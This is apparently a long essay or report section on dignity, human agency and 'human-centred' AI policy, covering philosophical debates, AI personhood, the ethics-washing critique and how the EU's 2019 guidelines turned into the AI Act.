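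In a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, "Dignity is a useless concept", the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that in medical ethics "dignity" means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy, and that where it seems to mean more, it is often a slogan. An easy way to apply her criticism to AI policy is to delete "dignity" from a rule and see whether the rule now requires anything different. Many rules would require the same things without the word.

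But some would not. Suppose care home staff used AI to make comic videos of a resident with advanced dementia and shared them among themselves. They would not be overriding any considered choice of his, and he would never find out. Most people would still think the staff had wronged him. Macklin could reply that "respect for persons" covers his case, and perhaps it does, but the phrase would then mean what others mean by "dignity".

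Protecting dignity can also mean restricting people's choices, which advocates of human agency may not want. In 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld a town's ban on dwarf-throwing contests in the name of human dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living by letting people throw him, had fought the ban. So the concept is not useless, but in that case it gave the state a reason to overrule a man's choice about his own life. A law that promises to protect both dignity and autonomy, as the Council of Europe's treaty does, leaves someone to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

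### Doing things that machines do better

*AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024) gives the fullest defence of human activities in the AI debate. Josiah Ober, a political theorist at Stanford, and John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, think that "human-centred" AI is only a reassuring phrase until someone explains what kind of being a human is. Following Aristotle, they describe humans as social animals that reason and communicate. In their view, a good life consists largely in using those capacities well, alone and with others, so nobody can provide it for someone else.

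This gives work a value apart from wages. People can achieve something at work, which for Ober and Tasioulas means using their powers to meet a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end. They can also form friendships around a common project and gain enough self-respect to meet their fellow citizens as equals. A universal basic income would not replace any of these benefits. Ober and Tasioulas would still welcome machines taking over dangerous or degrading work.

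John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, has suggested that people could find achievement elsewhere, in games. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. Ober and Tasioulas reply that the point of most games is trivial, such as getting a ball into a hole. A nurse's achievement depends partly on the patient's recovery, and skill at golf is not a substitute for that.

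It's a good reply, but it raises a problem for their own view. If a machine would nurse the patient better, the nurse's effort is no longer the best way to help the patient recover. Keeping her at the bedside so that she can achieve something would make nursing rather like a game, and the patient would get worse care. The more an activity's value depends on its results, the weaker the reason to keep people doing it when a machine gets better results.

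The defence is strongest where the person is part of the result. Ober and Tasioulas recall a forecast that school bus driving could be fully automated, and the objection that few parents would lock twenty children in a driverless vehicle with no adult. A driver also looks after the children, so a machine that only drives better does just part of the job. The person can also be part of the result in care. A visit from a friend comforts a sick woman partly because the friend gave up an afternoon for it, which a machine can't do.

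Art is harder to judge. Ober and Tasioulas open with the animator Hayao Miyazaki, who watched a demonstration of an AI-generated figure writhing across a floor and called it "an insult to life itself". Many people share his reaction, but it doesn't establish what the wrong is or who is wronged. People who care whether a human made a drawing have a good reason to want honest labels, but less reason to stop others from enjoying AI-generated drawings.

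### Taking the human side

Kant does not claim that species matters in itself, and neither does Aristotle on Ober and Tasioulas's reading. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer has spent much of his career arguing that it doesn't. In *Animal Liberation* (1975) he called favouring one's own species speciesism, a prejudice he compared to racism and sexism. He argued that if a pig and a person feel equally intense pain, the pain is equally bad, and species is no more relevant than skin colour. He did not conclude that all lives have the same value, since a being that makes plans for its future may lose more by dying, whatever its species.

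The English philosopher Bernard Williams answered him in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but argued that nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view from which things could matter. Things matter to people from within human lives, where "she's a human being" is an ordinary and sufficient reason to help someone. Williams thought this differed from racism, because racists seldom give colour alone as their reason and usually invent claims about intelligence or character to support their case.

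Williams then imagined wise, fair and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought the proper question would then be which side one was on, though some people might try to work out whether the aliens' reasoning was sound.

People have used that question to silence doubts in most wars and ethnic conflicts. Some racists have also treated race alone as enough to justify their views. But a modest version of Williams's view can survive these objections. A mother may feed her own child first without thinking that other children matter less, and without stealing their food. People might similarly favour humans and still owe a great deal to animals and perhaps to other beings.

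This version makes humans special only to other humans, so it doesn't make being human intrinsically valuable. Williams's aliens would have just as good a reason to favour aliens. It also has little to do with most disputes about automation. People who appeal against a benefits decision are human whether a person or a machine hears the appeal, so partiality towards humans is a reason to give them whichever is better for them. Only the alien story has wider relevance, since it suggests that people could have reason to resist being managed by outsiders, even wise and kind ones.

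### Who counts as human

Any capacity a philosopher picks as the source of human worth is likely to exclude some humans or include some non-humans, and often it does both. Moral reasoning, which Kant chose, seems to exclude newborn babies and people with advanced dementia. The ability to suffer would include them, along with pigs and possibly some future machines. Fluent language would exclude babies and include today's chatbots.

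One common reply is that humans typically can reason, so a baby shares in humanity's worth even before it can reason itself. Singer's side can fairly ask why an individual's standing should depend on what others of its kind can do. A religious basis for dignity avoids this difficulty. *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration by the Vatican's doctrine office, explicitly rejects the idea that only beings capable of reasoning have dignity. That position protects everyone, but it will persuade only those who share the belief behind it or have another reason to accept its conclusion.

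Aristotle's theory of slavery suggests a more practical reply. He held that natural slaves could follow reasoning but not deliberate for themselves. Ober and Tasioulas point out that he also admitted an observer could not tell such a person from anyone else. They think he persuaded himself that natural slaves existed because he could not see how a just city would get its work done without slaves. Officials who used a capacity test to judge human worth would probably face similar pressure to reach a convenient conclusion.

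A legislature can avoid a test of mental capacity by treating being human as enough for full worth, without claiming that it is necessary. This rule includes babies and people with dementia, and leaves open what people owe to animals or machines. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights starts this way, by declaring all human beings equal in dignity and rights. Its next sentence says that they are endowed with reason and conscience, which again raises the question of people who lack those capacities, but the Declaration does not require anyone to prove that they have them.

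Posthumanist critics object to the idea of "the human" itself. In *The Order of Things* (1966), the French philosopher Michel Foucault described "man", understood as both the one who studies and the thing studied, as a recent invention that might disappear. Critics of human-centred AI who draw on him note that definitions of the human have often been used to exclude some people. They worry that the popular aim of augmenting people with AI could make those who cannot or will not merge with the technology seem less than fully human. They also doubt that AI was ever "machine-centred", because even a harmful system serves some human's purposes. They think it would be more useful to ask whose purposes a system serves.

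Krištofík makes a related criticism of EU law, arguing that the "human" in human-centric AI is the self-governing, property-owning individual of liberal thought, who is opposed to the machine and must control it. He cites work on autonomous weapons by John Williams, who found that debates about "meaningful human control" left out the people living under the drones. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group, has called its human-centric approach anachronistic and trivially true.

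In its place, Krištofík proposes to treat people, AI systems and the environment as parts of one network. He builds on Floridi's "information ethics", which gives inherent value to everything that exists as information. One benefit he claims is better accountability, and he cites a study of courts by Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella. It found that accountability improved when courts made AI fully part of their workflow instead of treating it as a tool outside legal reasoning.

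These critics are right that some human-centred language is narrow. But when they object that a definition excludes people under drones or people without implants, they are assuming that people have equal worth. Without that assumption, the exclusion would not be a wrong. Krištofík seems to accept this, since he insists that his approach does not require anyone to abandon human values and would protect them more fully. His alternative is also hard to apply. If an applicant and the applicant's file both have inherent value, a benefits office still needs to know that the applicant matters more, and a network without a prior hierarchy doesn't establish that.

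### Moral status and legal personhood for AI

If being human is enough for full worth but not necessary for it, an AI system could in principle have some moral status, meaning that people would owe it something for its own sake. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility of conscious or robustly agentic AI in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness and robust agency. Others think the idea is confused. According to Krištofík, Floridi recalls having to keep phrases such as AI with "subjective experience" out of the expert group's drafts.

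Speakers at a Vatican event expressed both attitudes. Fernández stressed the encyclical's argument that AI cannot replicate the human capacity to suffer, grow and love. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called aspects of advanced AI systems "mysterious, even unsettling". Strange behaviour is poor evidence that these systems suffer, but it is a reason not to be too sure of what they lack.

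Legal personhood is a separate matter. It lets an entity own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Companies have it, although nobody thinks they feel pain. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The following year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that deny personhood to AI, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration would rule it out too.

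The best argument for banning legal personhood for machines is that a company could otherwise blame an "electronic person" with no assets for the harm its product did, and the victim would get nothing. This argument doesn't depend on human superiority or on whether the machine has an inner life. It also doesn't show that people may do whatever they like to machines, since cruelty to animals is a crime even though they have no legal personhood in most countries.

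Ober and Tasioulas draw a stronger conclusion from Aristotle's mistake. They want AI systems to remain "intelligent tools" and oppose building machines with human-like reason, partly because using such machines as tools would be wrong. A government that permanently banned AI personhood while its companies raced to build human-like AI would risk allowing that wrong. But Ober and Tasioulas also hold that a being with a different nature would have a different morality, so their account leaves it unclear what people would owe such a being beyond not enslaving it.

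### A rule that reserves a task for people

In the disability appeals example, if the AI system got 4 in every 100 wrong and human adjudicators got 7 wrong, a rule that only people may decide appeals would lead to 700 mistakes in 10,000 appeals instead of 400. Some of the extra 300 mistakes would give money to people who don't qualify, but others would leave disabled people without money they are legally owed.

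Kant's argument supports part of the rule. The office owes each applicant reasons because she can understand and dispute them, and a decision made for hidden or irrelevant reasons does not treat her as someone who can, even if it is correct. Ober and Tasioulas give the example of Lex Machina, which predicts the outcome of patent cases about as well as top lawyers do, partly from the names of the judge and the parties. But an AI system that disclosed the actual basis for its decisions, with an official who had to answer for the result, would meet much of this objection. The people who lose money through the extra mistakes are also ends in themselves, and it is hard to see how the state respects their dignity by sending them to a less accurate judge against their wishes.

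The religious argument gives more weight to the meeting between two people. If a person is always more than her data profile, an official should be able to consider her in person, not only through her file. This does not require the official to ignore a more accurate assessment, and the tradition's strong concern for the poor is itself a reason to avoid wrong refusals.

Ober and Tasioulas come closest to defending the rule as it stands. They propose a new human right to a human decision, and welfare eligibility is one of their examples. Besides reasons and accountability, they appeal to solidarity. A human judge who shows mercy can think that she might have ended up in the same position, so the same lenient decision from a machine would not mean the same thing. They add that judges who no longer decide cases will lose the skill, and with it the ability to check the machine. Their right would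 forbid AI altogether only for some decisions. For others, it would let people opt out in advance or appeal to a human afterwards. They leave it to democratic debate to settle which decisions belong in each group.

Williams's partiality is a reason to choose whatever serves the applicants, which could well be the machine. It would also be a reason not to hand over the running of society as a whole, but handing over one category of appeals is far more limited.

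A state whose citizens disagree about religion and the good life cannot use all of these grounds as they are. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that the state should justify its basic principles in terms that citizens with different outlooks can accept. Equal worth meets that standard because Kantians, Catholics and many others accept it for their own reasons. When UNESCO consulted thinkers about human rights in 1947, the philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that they could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. People with different outlooks can likewise accept the right to be given reasons for a decision and to have someone answer for it.

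A different claim is that judging is part of a good human life. Ober and Tasioulas reject Rawls's view that the state should be neutral about what makes a life good, and side with liberals such as Joseph Raz who think it should help people to flourish. They are right that real states often do this, for example by paying for orchestras, but states do so without forcing anyone to attend. A state could likewise train adjudicators and fund human services on the ground that human judgement is valuable, without burdening applicants who do not want it. Ober and Tasioulas would have some sympathy with this, since they hold that a coerced choice cannot be virtuous. Species membership is the least suitable basis for policy in a pluralist state, and the least useful, because equal worth already protects every human.

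A narrower version of the legislature's rule is still defensible. Applicants could choose whether the AI system or a person decides their appeal, and the office would have to tell them the error rates of both. If 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants chose a person, and their cases were no harder than the rest, the office would expect 460 mistakes, which is 60 more than if the AI system decided every appeal and 240 fewer than under the original rule. Taxpayers would bear some of the cost of the extra 60 mistakes, but any applicant who lost money through one would at least have chosen the risk. The legislature would need another reason to forbid the AI system to applicants who want it, such as evidence that the office could no longer find competent adjudicators if too few people asked for them.

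## Is human-centred language in AI policy mostly rhetoric?

People who want policy to protect human agency can still doubt that mentioning it in a declaration achieves anything. Sceptics make four different criticisms of human-centred language, often together, and evidence for one may not support another. Suppose a minister announces that the welfare office's new AI system is "human-centred".

- The phrase is empty if it rules nothing out, so that the office would run the system the same way without it. The minister may be entirely sincere.
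- It is deceptive if the minister uses it to make applicants believe something false, for example that a person will read their files.
- It is co-opted if campaigners gave the phrase a demanding meaning and the company selling the system then bent it to suit its product.
- It is a substitute for rules if parliament was going to pass a law on benefit appeals and the announcement persuaded it not to bother.

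Evidence for some of these charges counts against others. Hard lobbying by companies suggests that they co-opted the text, but it also makes it less likely that the text is empty, because companies have little reason to fight over the wording of a text that requires nothing.

### Humans at the centre, on paper

Blaszczyk (2025), in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy*, comes closest to calling human-centred language empty. He uses "nominal legal humanism" for law that puts the human being at the centre formally but not in substance. His example is copyright. American judges say that human authors are at the centre of copyright law, but an illustrator worried about image generators can't conclude from this that the law will refuse to protect works people make with AI, or that human creators will get paid. The money usually goes to publishers and other intermediaries. Blaszczyk thinks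 the comforting language also draws attention away from proposals for reform.

US law supports his point in a way he doesn't mention. When employees create something as part of their job, the legal author is normally the employer, which is often a company. If a studio replaces its illustrators with an image generator, the principle that authors are human gives them no claim against the studio.

Still, the principle has some effect. In March 2025 a US appeals court upheld a refusal to register a picture because the applicant had named an AI system as its only author. A studio that wants to stop rivals from copying its pictures therefore has a reason to keep people involved in making them. (How many people, and on what pay, is another matter.)

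Blaszczyk also points out that politicians with opposite programmes use the same words. President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI made "human flourishing" one of its main aims, within a strongly deregulatory framework. Andrew Ferguson, as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, used the phrase 17 times in one conversation. Vice-President JD Vance argued for deregulation in a Paris speech and promised that AI would "never replace human beings". People who want much stricter rules also appeal to human flourishing. Lobbyists also use appeals to human values to support opposing demands. OpenAI asked for a permissive reading of copyright law in the name of freedom and democracy, while the Motion Picture Association invoked human creativity to ask for a stricter one.

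Blaszczyk's examples show that "human flourishing" can't settle whether to regulate, so anyone who wants a particular result has to write it down. Such language may still be meaningful. Supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage both appeal to fairness, and both mean something by it.

He also concedes that if Europe's efforts had no significance, lobbyists would surely not be trying to destroy them.

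### The ethics-washing charge

The term "ethics washing" is older than most of the documents people now apply it to. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits it to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner's main complaint was that policymakers who could not or would not regulate had found an easy alternative in ethics, which had become the new name for industry self-regulation.

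In one of his examples, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed during a conference panel how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and took no responsibility for it.

Wagner also objected to the European Commission's plan to base voluntary AI guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He argued that the Charter is already law and should simply be implemented. In his view, copying a right into a voluntary guideline turns it into a "potential" right that nobody can claim in court. He has a point, but the Charter is addressed mainly to EU institutions and governments, so asking companies to respect the same values does add something.

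The best-known accusation came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group that wrote those guidelines. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. His charge is partly one of deception, because the definition requires that intent and excludes a debate that slows down a law by accident.

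In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta (2019) reported accounts of what happened from Metzinger and other members. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members pushed to remove the term "red lines". Neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text, which covers tensions between principles and how to weigh them. Of the 52 members, 23 came from companies and three from lobbying associations, while only four were experts in ethics.

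Metzinger was not a neutral witness, since his proposals to the Parliament included spending 12.5% of the planned investment on a European ethics hub and a network of universities, which would have benefited philosophers like him. But Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member of the group, also said that industry dominated it, and that the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope got the red lines removed.

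Not every cut came from industry. The group also dropped a section on long-term risks, including the possibility of AI systems becoming conscious or escaping human control. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the section stayed in.

Metzinger harshly criticised the guidelines but also praised them. In extracts from his op-ed in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. He describes the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also as the best in the world on the subject. Two years later, he told the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the basic European idea was exactly right.

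The story of the red lines is good evidence that companies resisted firm commitments, but weaker evidence that the ethics debate delayed any law. Klöver and Fanta do report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the ethics guidelines would be late. That suited companies that wanted no new law, but the delay lasted only months, since the group published its policy recommendations in June 2019.

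### Rights language and risk management

Many legal scholars, most influentially Anu Bradford in *Digital Empires* (2023), describe EU technology law as rights-driven and human-centric. Mei and Sag reject that description in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025), arguing that EU lawmakers use rights as "rhetorical cover" for tools that contain risks and keep institutions stable.

Mei and Sag argue that European states have tried since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 to stop any one of them from dominating the others, and that the EU inherited this concern with balance. The EU's limits on government deficits reflect it, as does its principle that decisions belong at the most local level that can handle them. AI could upset the balance again, so they think it makes sense for the EU to contain it, using shared rights as a means. They then compare EU and US rules on data privacy,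 cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation. They conclude that a country can decline to copy EU law without showing contempt for rights, but not that the American approach is better.

The historical argument is limited because a concern with stability in the seventeenth century is weak evidence of what a law does in 2024. One of the paper's own examples even points the other way, since the Huguenot pamphleteers it cites invoked natural rights to justify armed resistance rather than to keep the peace. A law can also manage risk and protect rights at the same time. Fire regulations, for example, manage risk in a way that protects tenants' right to life.

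The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci makes a better case by looking at the duties the AI Act imposes. In *The European Union's AI Settlement* (2025), he notes that a company offering a high-risk AI system must identify risks, reduce them, and then judge whether the "residual risk" is acceptable, which is how regulators treat toys and lifts.

He contrasts this with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, an organisation that still expects a high risk to people after taking precautions must consult the regulator before it goes ahead. Under the AI Act, a welfare office would assess its new system's effects on fundamental rights and file a summary, but would not have to wait for approval.

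Gauci slightly overstates the case when he suggests that no authority can stop a system on rights grounds. Under Article 82 of the Act, as adopted, market surveillance authorities must demand changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers fundamental rights. But this is a power to correct systems, and it depends on an official deciding to use it. An applicant can complain but cannot compel the official to act. So Mei and Sag are right about how the Act works, though rights play a larger part in it than they acknowledge.

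The mismatch between the AI Act's language and its legal mechanisms is probably not deception. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power to, and the Act's main legal basis is the power to create a single market, as Smuha and Yeung explain in *The European Union's AI Act* (2025). Even lawmakers who cared only about dignity would have had to write much of the Act as a market law. But that explanation doesn't help a citizen who hears "fundamental rights" and expects rights she can enforce in court.

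### Capture by the market

Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom*, think the problem goes deeper than wording. They argue that corporations shape AI policy by lobbying, by choosing to develop the kinds of AI most useful to capital, and by leaving other people to bear the social and environmental harms. Regulators, they say, then see their task as helping everyone to adopt AI at an acceptable level of risk. One of the four authors, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the Commission's expert group.

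Their most interesting claim is that AI law treats the human in "human-centred" as a rational, self-sufficient person who reads the notice, weighs the options, consents, and sues if something goes wrong. Data protection law relies on such consent even though hardly anyone can follow where their data goes. People who don't fit this picture have to qualify as "vulnerable" to get special protection, although everyone depends on others. Harm to groups or society gets less attention because the law mainly addresses effects on particular individuals.

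If welfare applicants must click "I agree" before claiming benefits, the law treats each of them as having exercised autonomy, even though they need the money too much to refuse. A rule can be sincerely human-centred in this sense and still mainly protect the kind of agency that is convenient for companies. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute makes the related argument that asking whether ChatGPT is useful distracts from asking whether OpenAI's power is good for society.

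Ericson and colleagues want governments to use penalties other than fines, which large firms can treat as a minor operating cost. Regulators could suspend a system, order its redesign or exclude its maker from public contracts. Ericson and colleagues also want limits on lobbying and on officials moving into industry jobs, a right for workers and communities to halt harmful systems, and public investment in data, computing power and AI laboratories.

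Capture can be made to explain almost any outcome, which weakens it as an explanation. A weak law shows that companies got their way, and a strong one can count as a concession that protects the system. The argument is more convincing when someone can show who asked for which change, as with the red lines. Ericson and colleagues criticise human rights law for its individualism but still recommend it as a practical guide to human well-being, so they evidently think people can put the language to good use.

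### What vague promises are good for

Vague language has defenders too. In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do, much as Maritain's philosophers agreed on a list of human rights. On this view, demanding a shared theory of autonomy from the governments that back the OECD's AI principles would be foolish, because they would never have produced one.

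But Sunstein was mainly defending agreement on particular outcomes. For example, a bishop, a trade unionist and a safety engineer can all want a stop button on an AI system for different reasons. By contrast, people who endorse "human-centred AI" agree on the abstraction but disagree about what it requires. Sunstein recognised that constitutions often begin this way. Agreeing on an abstraction allows the parties to sign a text, but they still have to argue about its meaning later.

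The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster offered a different defence, which he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". He had studied how people argue when they write constitutions. In public, a delegate can't easily say that a proposal suits his own interests, so he gives a reason that sounds impartial. He may then have to stick to that reason when it no longer suits him, or look like a fraud. He also can't choose a principle that fits his interests too perfectly, because everyone would recognise his motive. So even an insincere speaker can end up supporting a fairer rule than he wanted.

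Vance's promise in Paris shows the strength and weakness of this idea. If a federal agency replaces its clerks with AI, their union can quote him. But he could answer that he meant humanity in general, or that the clerks will find better jobs. Vague promises are easier to agree on, but it is harder to prove that anyone has broken them. Elster's mechanism works only if the wording is fairly precise and the audience's disapproval would hurt the speaker.

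The remaining defence is that soft law can harden. In "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal measured the hardness of law by how binding it is, how precise it is, and how far states let an independent body interpret and enforce it. Governments that are unsure what they want can start low on all three and move up as they learn from experience. A soft text is easier to negotiate, and it gives later drafters familiar wording to work from.

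Privacy law moved roughly from voluntary principles to binding rules. Principles from the OECD's voluntary guidelines of 1980 reappear in the EU's 1995 data protection directive and then in the GDPR, which allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. But people tend to remember the voluntary principles that became binding. The UN adopted voluntary principles on business and human rights in 2011, and governments were still negotiating a binding treaty more than a decade later.

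Wagner is more pessimistic about how ethics guidelines harden into law. He called the Commission's AI ethics "quasi-binding", since it would become law only if companies violated it often and publicly enough. He wondered whether people who believed in the guidelines ought to break them to make the Commission act.

### From the 2019 guidelines to the AI Act

The expert group's "human agency and oversight" is the best available test of these theories, because half of it did become hard law.

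In 2018 the European Commission did not want new legislation. The GDPR had just taken effect, and industry was warning that regulation would put Europe even further behind. The Commission asked the expert group for voluntary guidelines instead, and the group published them in April 2019. Two months later it published 33 recommendations, which attracted much less attention. According to Smuha and Yeung, the group asked governments to make the guidelines mandatory in the public sector. It also asked the Commission to consider requiring companies to assess their systems' effects on rights, consult the people affected and offer effective redress. Within weeks Ursula von der Leyen, about to become Commission president, promised legislation. Smuha and Yeung say we will never know whether the recommendations prompted her.

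The White Paper of February 2020 modelled new duties on the guidelines' seven requirements, but only for "high-risk" AI. It left out most of the group's advice on democracy and the rule of law, and it dropped the group's category of unacceptable risk. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

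The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal now banned some practices but gave no rights to people subject to AI systems. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, asked for more exceptions and wanted to let companies judge for themselves whether a system on the high-risk list was really high-risk. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 added remedies, public participation and compulsory rights assessments, but kept the Council's self-assessment.

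The table sets the main parts of the 2019 requirement beside the Act as legislators adopted it in 2024.

| In the 2019 guidelines | In the 2024 Act | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| People can oversee AI systems | Article 14: makers must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand, override and stop them. Article 26: users must give that job to someone with the competence and authority to do it | Any such duty for systems outside the high-risk category |
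| An assessment of effects on fundamental rights before development | Article 27: an assessment before first use | Most private users of high-risk AI are exempt, and the assessment comes after the design is finished |
| AI supports informed choices and does not manipulate people | Article 5: a ban on manipulative techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Any duty to support people's choices; manipulation without significant harm is outside the ban |
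| A right not to face purely automated decisions with serious effects | Article 86: a right to an explanation of some decisions involving high-risk AI | The Act adds no right to a human decision, though the GDPR has a limited one |
| People decide whether and how to use AI in light of its wider effects on society | Article 14: the overseer can decide not to use the system in a particular situation | Any say for the public |

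The Act's ban on manipulation shows how much the meaning of human-centred language can change when it is written into law. The ban comes closer to protecting agency than anything else in the Act, because it covers techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. But it applies only if the resulting decision also causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. The ban therefore treats the loss of agency as a cause of harm and leaves open whether that loss is itself a harm.

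The human-centred requirements that became binding are mostly ones a product inspector can check, such as a working override. At the welfare office, the caseworker would be able to use the override, while the applicant would get an explanation. Whether caseworkers use such powers well is a separate and largely empirical question. Mantelero (2025) sees a weakness in the whole design because it sorts AI by risk without putting principles written specifically for AI at its centre.

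The self-assessment clause survived as well. It lets the maker of a listed system avoid the high-risk duties by judging, for instance, that the system only does preparatory work for a human decision. An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that even preparatory work can strongly influence the outcome, since people tend to accept what a machine gives them. It suggests that companies should at least have had to apply for a waiver. The article describes the compulsory rights assessments as an improvement, because early drafts placed almost no duties on the organisations that use AI.

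Industry got Metzinger's red lines removed from a voluntary document in 2019, but five years later three of the four returned, in weaker form, in the binding AI Act. The Act bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. It bans live facial recognition by police in public places, except to search for victims, prevent an imminent threat or find people suspected of certain serious crimes. AI systems that deal directly with people must generally make clear that they are AI. The fourth red line, on autonomous weapons, is missing because the Act does not cover military uses.

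Sceptics who expected the ethics debate to replace law were wrong about the EU, at least up to 2024. But the guidelines can't have contributed much to the bans, because the red lines were no longer in them. A mixture of the group's later recommendations, public criticism and pressure from the Parliament probably brought the red lines back. Soft law may become binding less because of its wording than because the people who lost the argument over that wording keep pressing their case.

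### The case against giving up on ethics

Some critics conclude that talk of ethics is a waste of time and that only law and politics matter. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti calls this view "ethics bashing" in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), and argues that these critics repeat the mistake of the companies they attack, because both treat ethics as a tool for public relations. Law and politics still involve moral questions, since people have to decide which laws and policies are worth having.

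Her example, in the longer version of the article that appeared in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), is surveillance. Someone may object that it stops people from developing freely, leads to harm such as discrimination, or fails to treat people as equals. These objections support different policies. A person worried about harm might accept surveillance with good safeguards, while someone who finds it disrespectful might want to ban nearly all of it. The same goes for the welfare office. Better testing is needed if its decisions are wrong, but testing won't help if the problem is that applicants get no reasons. "Human-centred" covers both complaints, and it takes moral argument to separate them.

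In 2019 Google announced an outside council on responsible AI and withdrew it about a week later, after 2,556 employees had signed a petition against one member. Bietti thinks the membership was only part of the problem, because it also matters whether such a council can restrain a company's pursuit of profit. She argues that moral reasoning itself leads to the conclusion that corporate ethics efforts are by and large wrong.

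Bietti is less convincing when she says that ethics loses moral value for society the more people pursue it for its results. An applicant who gets her benefits back has no reason to care whether the minister valued the ethical inquiry for its own sake. But Bietti's main point stands, and the ethics-washing critics mostly agree with it. Ben Green, who edited the special issue, writes in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) that the dispute is about what ethics involves and who gets to define it, not whether it is desirable. Wagner also wanted to keep ethical commitments, but with outside participation, independent oversight, open decisions, a stable list of standards, a guarantee that they do not replace rights, and a clear statement of what happens when they conflict with the law.

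### What each side should expect

Both sides can expect governments and companies to keep saying that AI should be human-centred, so continued use of the phrase doesn't support either side. Their predictions differ on almost everything else.

| If the language is mostly... | ...then we should see | It would count against this if |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Courts and regulators deciding cases just as they would without it | A court settled a doubtful case in someone's favour because of a law's human-centred purpose |
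| Deceptive | Organisations hiding figures on how often people can overrule or contest AI | They published unflattering figures without being forced to |
| Co-opted | Lawmakers dropping the duties companies dislike and keeping the wording | Expensive duties survived organised opposition |
| A substitute for rules | Voluntary commitments serving as a reason to delay or weaken laws | Voluntary commitments regularly led to laws that kept their main protections |

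Defenders have to make predictions as well. If Sunstein's argument applies, governments that signed the same vague principle should gradually agree on specific rules, even if they still disagree about the reasons. If soft law hardens, later versions should be more precise and easier to enforce, and setbacks should be temporary. Elster's argument implies that breaking a public promise has consequences, so ministers who want to remove a protection should have to defend the change as good for people, and should sometimes give up because they can't.

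The most informative cases will be those where a government has promised human oversight, put it into law, and then learned how burdensome it is. Sceptics would expect the government to keep repeating the promise in speeches while delaying or narrowing the legal duty. A delay is compatible with the defenders' view only if the duty then takes effect with its main protections intact.

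## Whose agency should be protected, and over which decisions?

DG Humana uses an invented example to ask whose agency the European Commission's advisers had in mind when they called for its protection. Every morning, a clerk in a housing office receives a list of 200 applicants ranked by an AI tool, with a one-line reason beside each name. She may move anyone up or down, and her managers tell her that this is the safeguard, but she has only forty minutes to review the list, or 12 seconds per applicant.

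A regulator told to "preserve human agency" in this office could try to help at least four parties, each of whom needs something different. The clerk can change the list, but she can't see what the tool left out or how it reached its reasons. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on AI assistants, makes the general point that having the final say over whether to use an AI system's work does not by itself establish control over the resulting action. The clerk also needs more time and better information.

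The applicant needs to see her file. If the tool ranked her 143rd because it has her old address, a clerk with more time might notice the error, but the applicant almost certainly would.

The housing office bought the tool and may be unable to stop using it. If the supplier keeps the formula secret, the office can't decide how much weight to give overcrowding relative to years on the waiting list, so it needs a better contract. The voters, whose council authorised the purchase, may not know that anyone made that decision, so they need the council to publish and debate the criteria.

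These remedies compete for staff time. Giving the clerk three minutes per name would take ten hours for each list. In the same ten hours, the office could give a half-hour review to 20 applicants who ask for one. The first option gives the clerk more agency, while the second gives more to applicants who are confident enough to ask.

One party's decisions can also limit another's agency. When the clerk moves one applicant up the list, she moves others down. If the council has voted to put families with children first and the clerk uses her discretion to favour an elderly man, she exercises her own agency but weakens that of the voters.

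Deciding whose agency to protect still leaves open what counts as agency for them. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) draws four different conceptions of agency from the literature that participants brought to a single workshop. Several of the choices between these conceptions would change what a regulator does.

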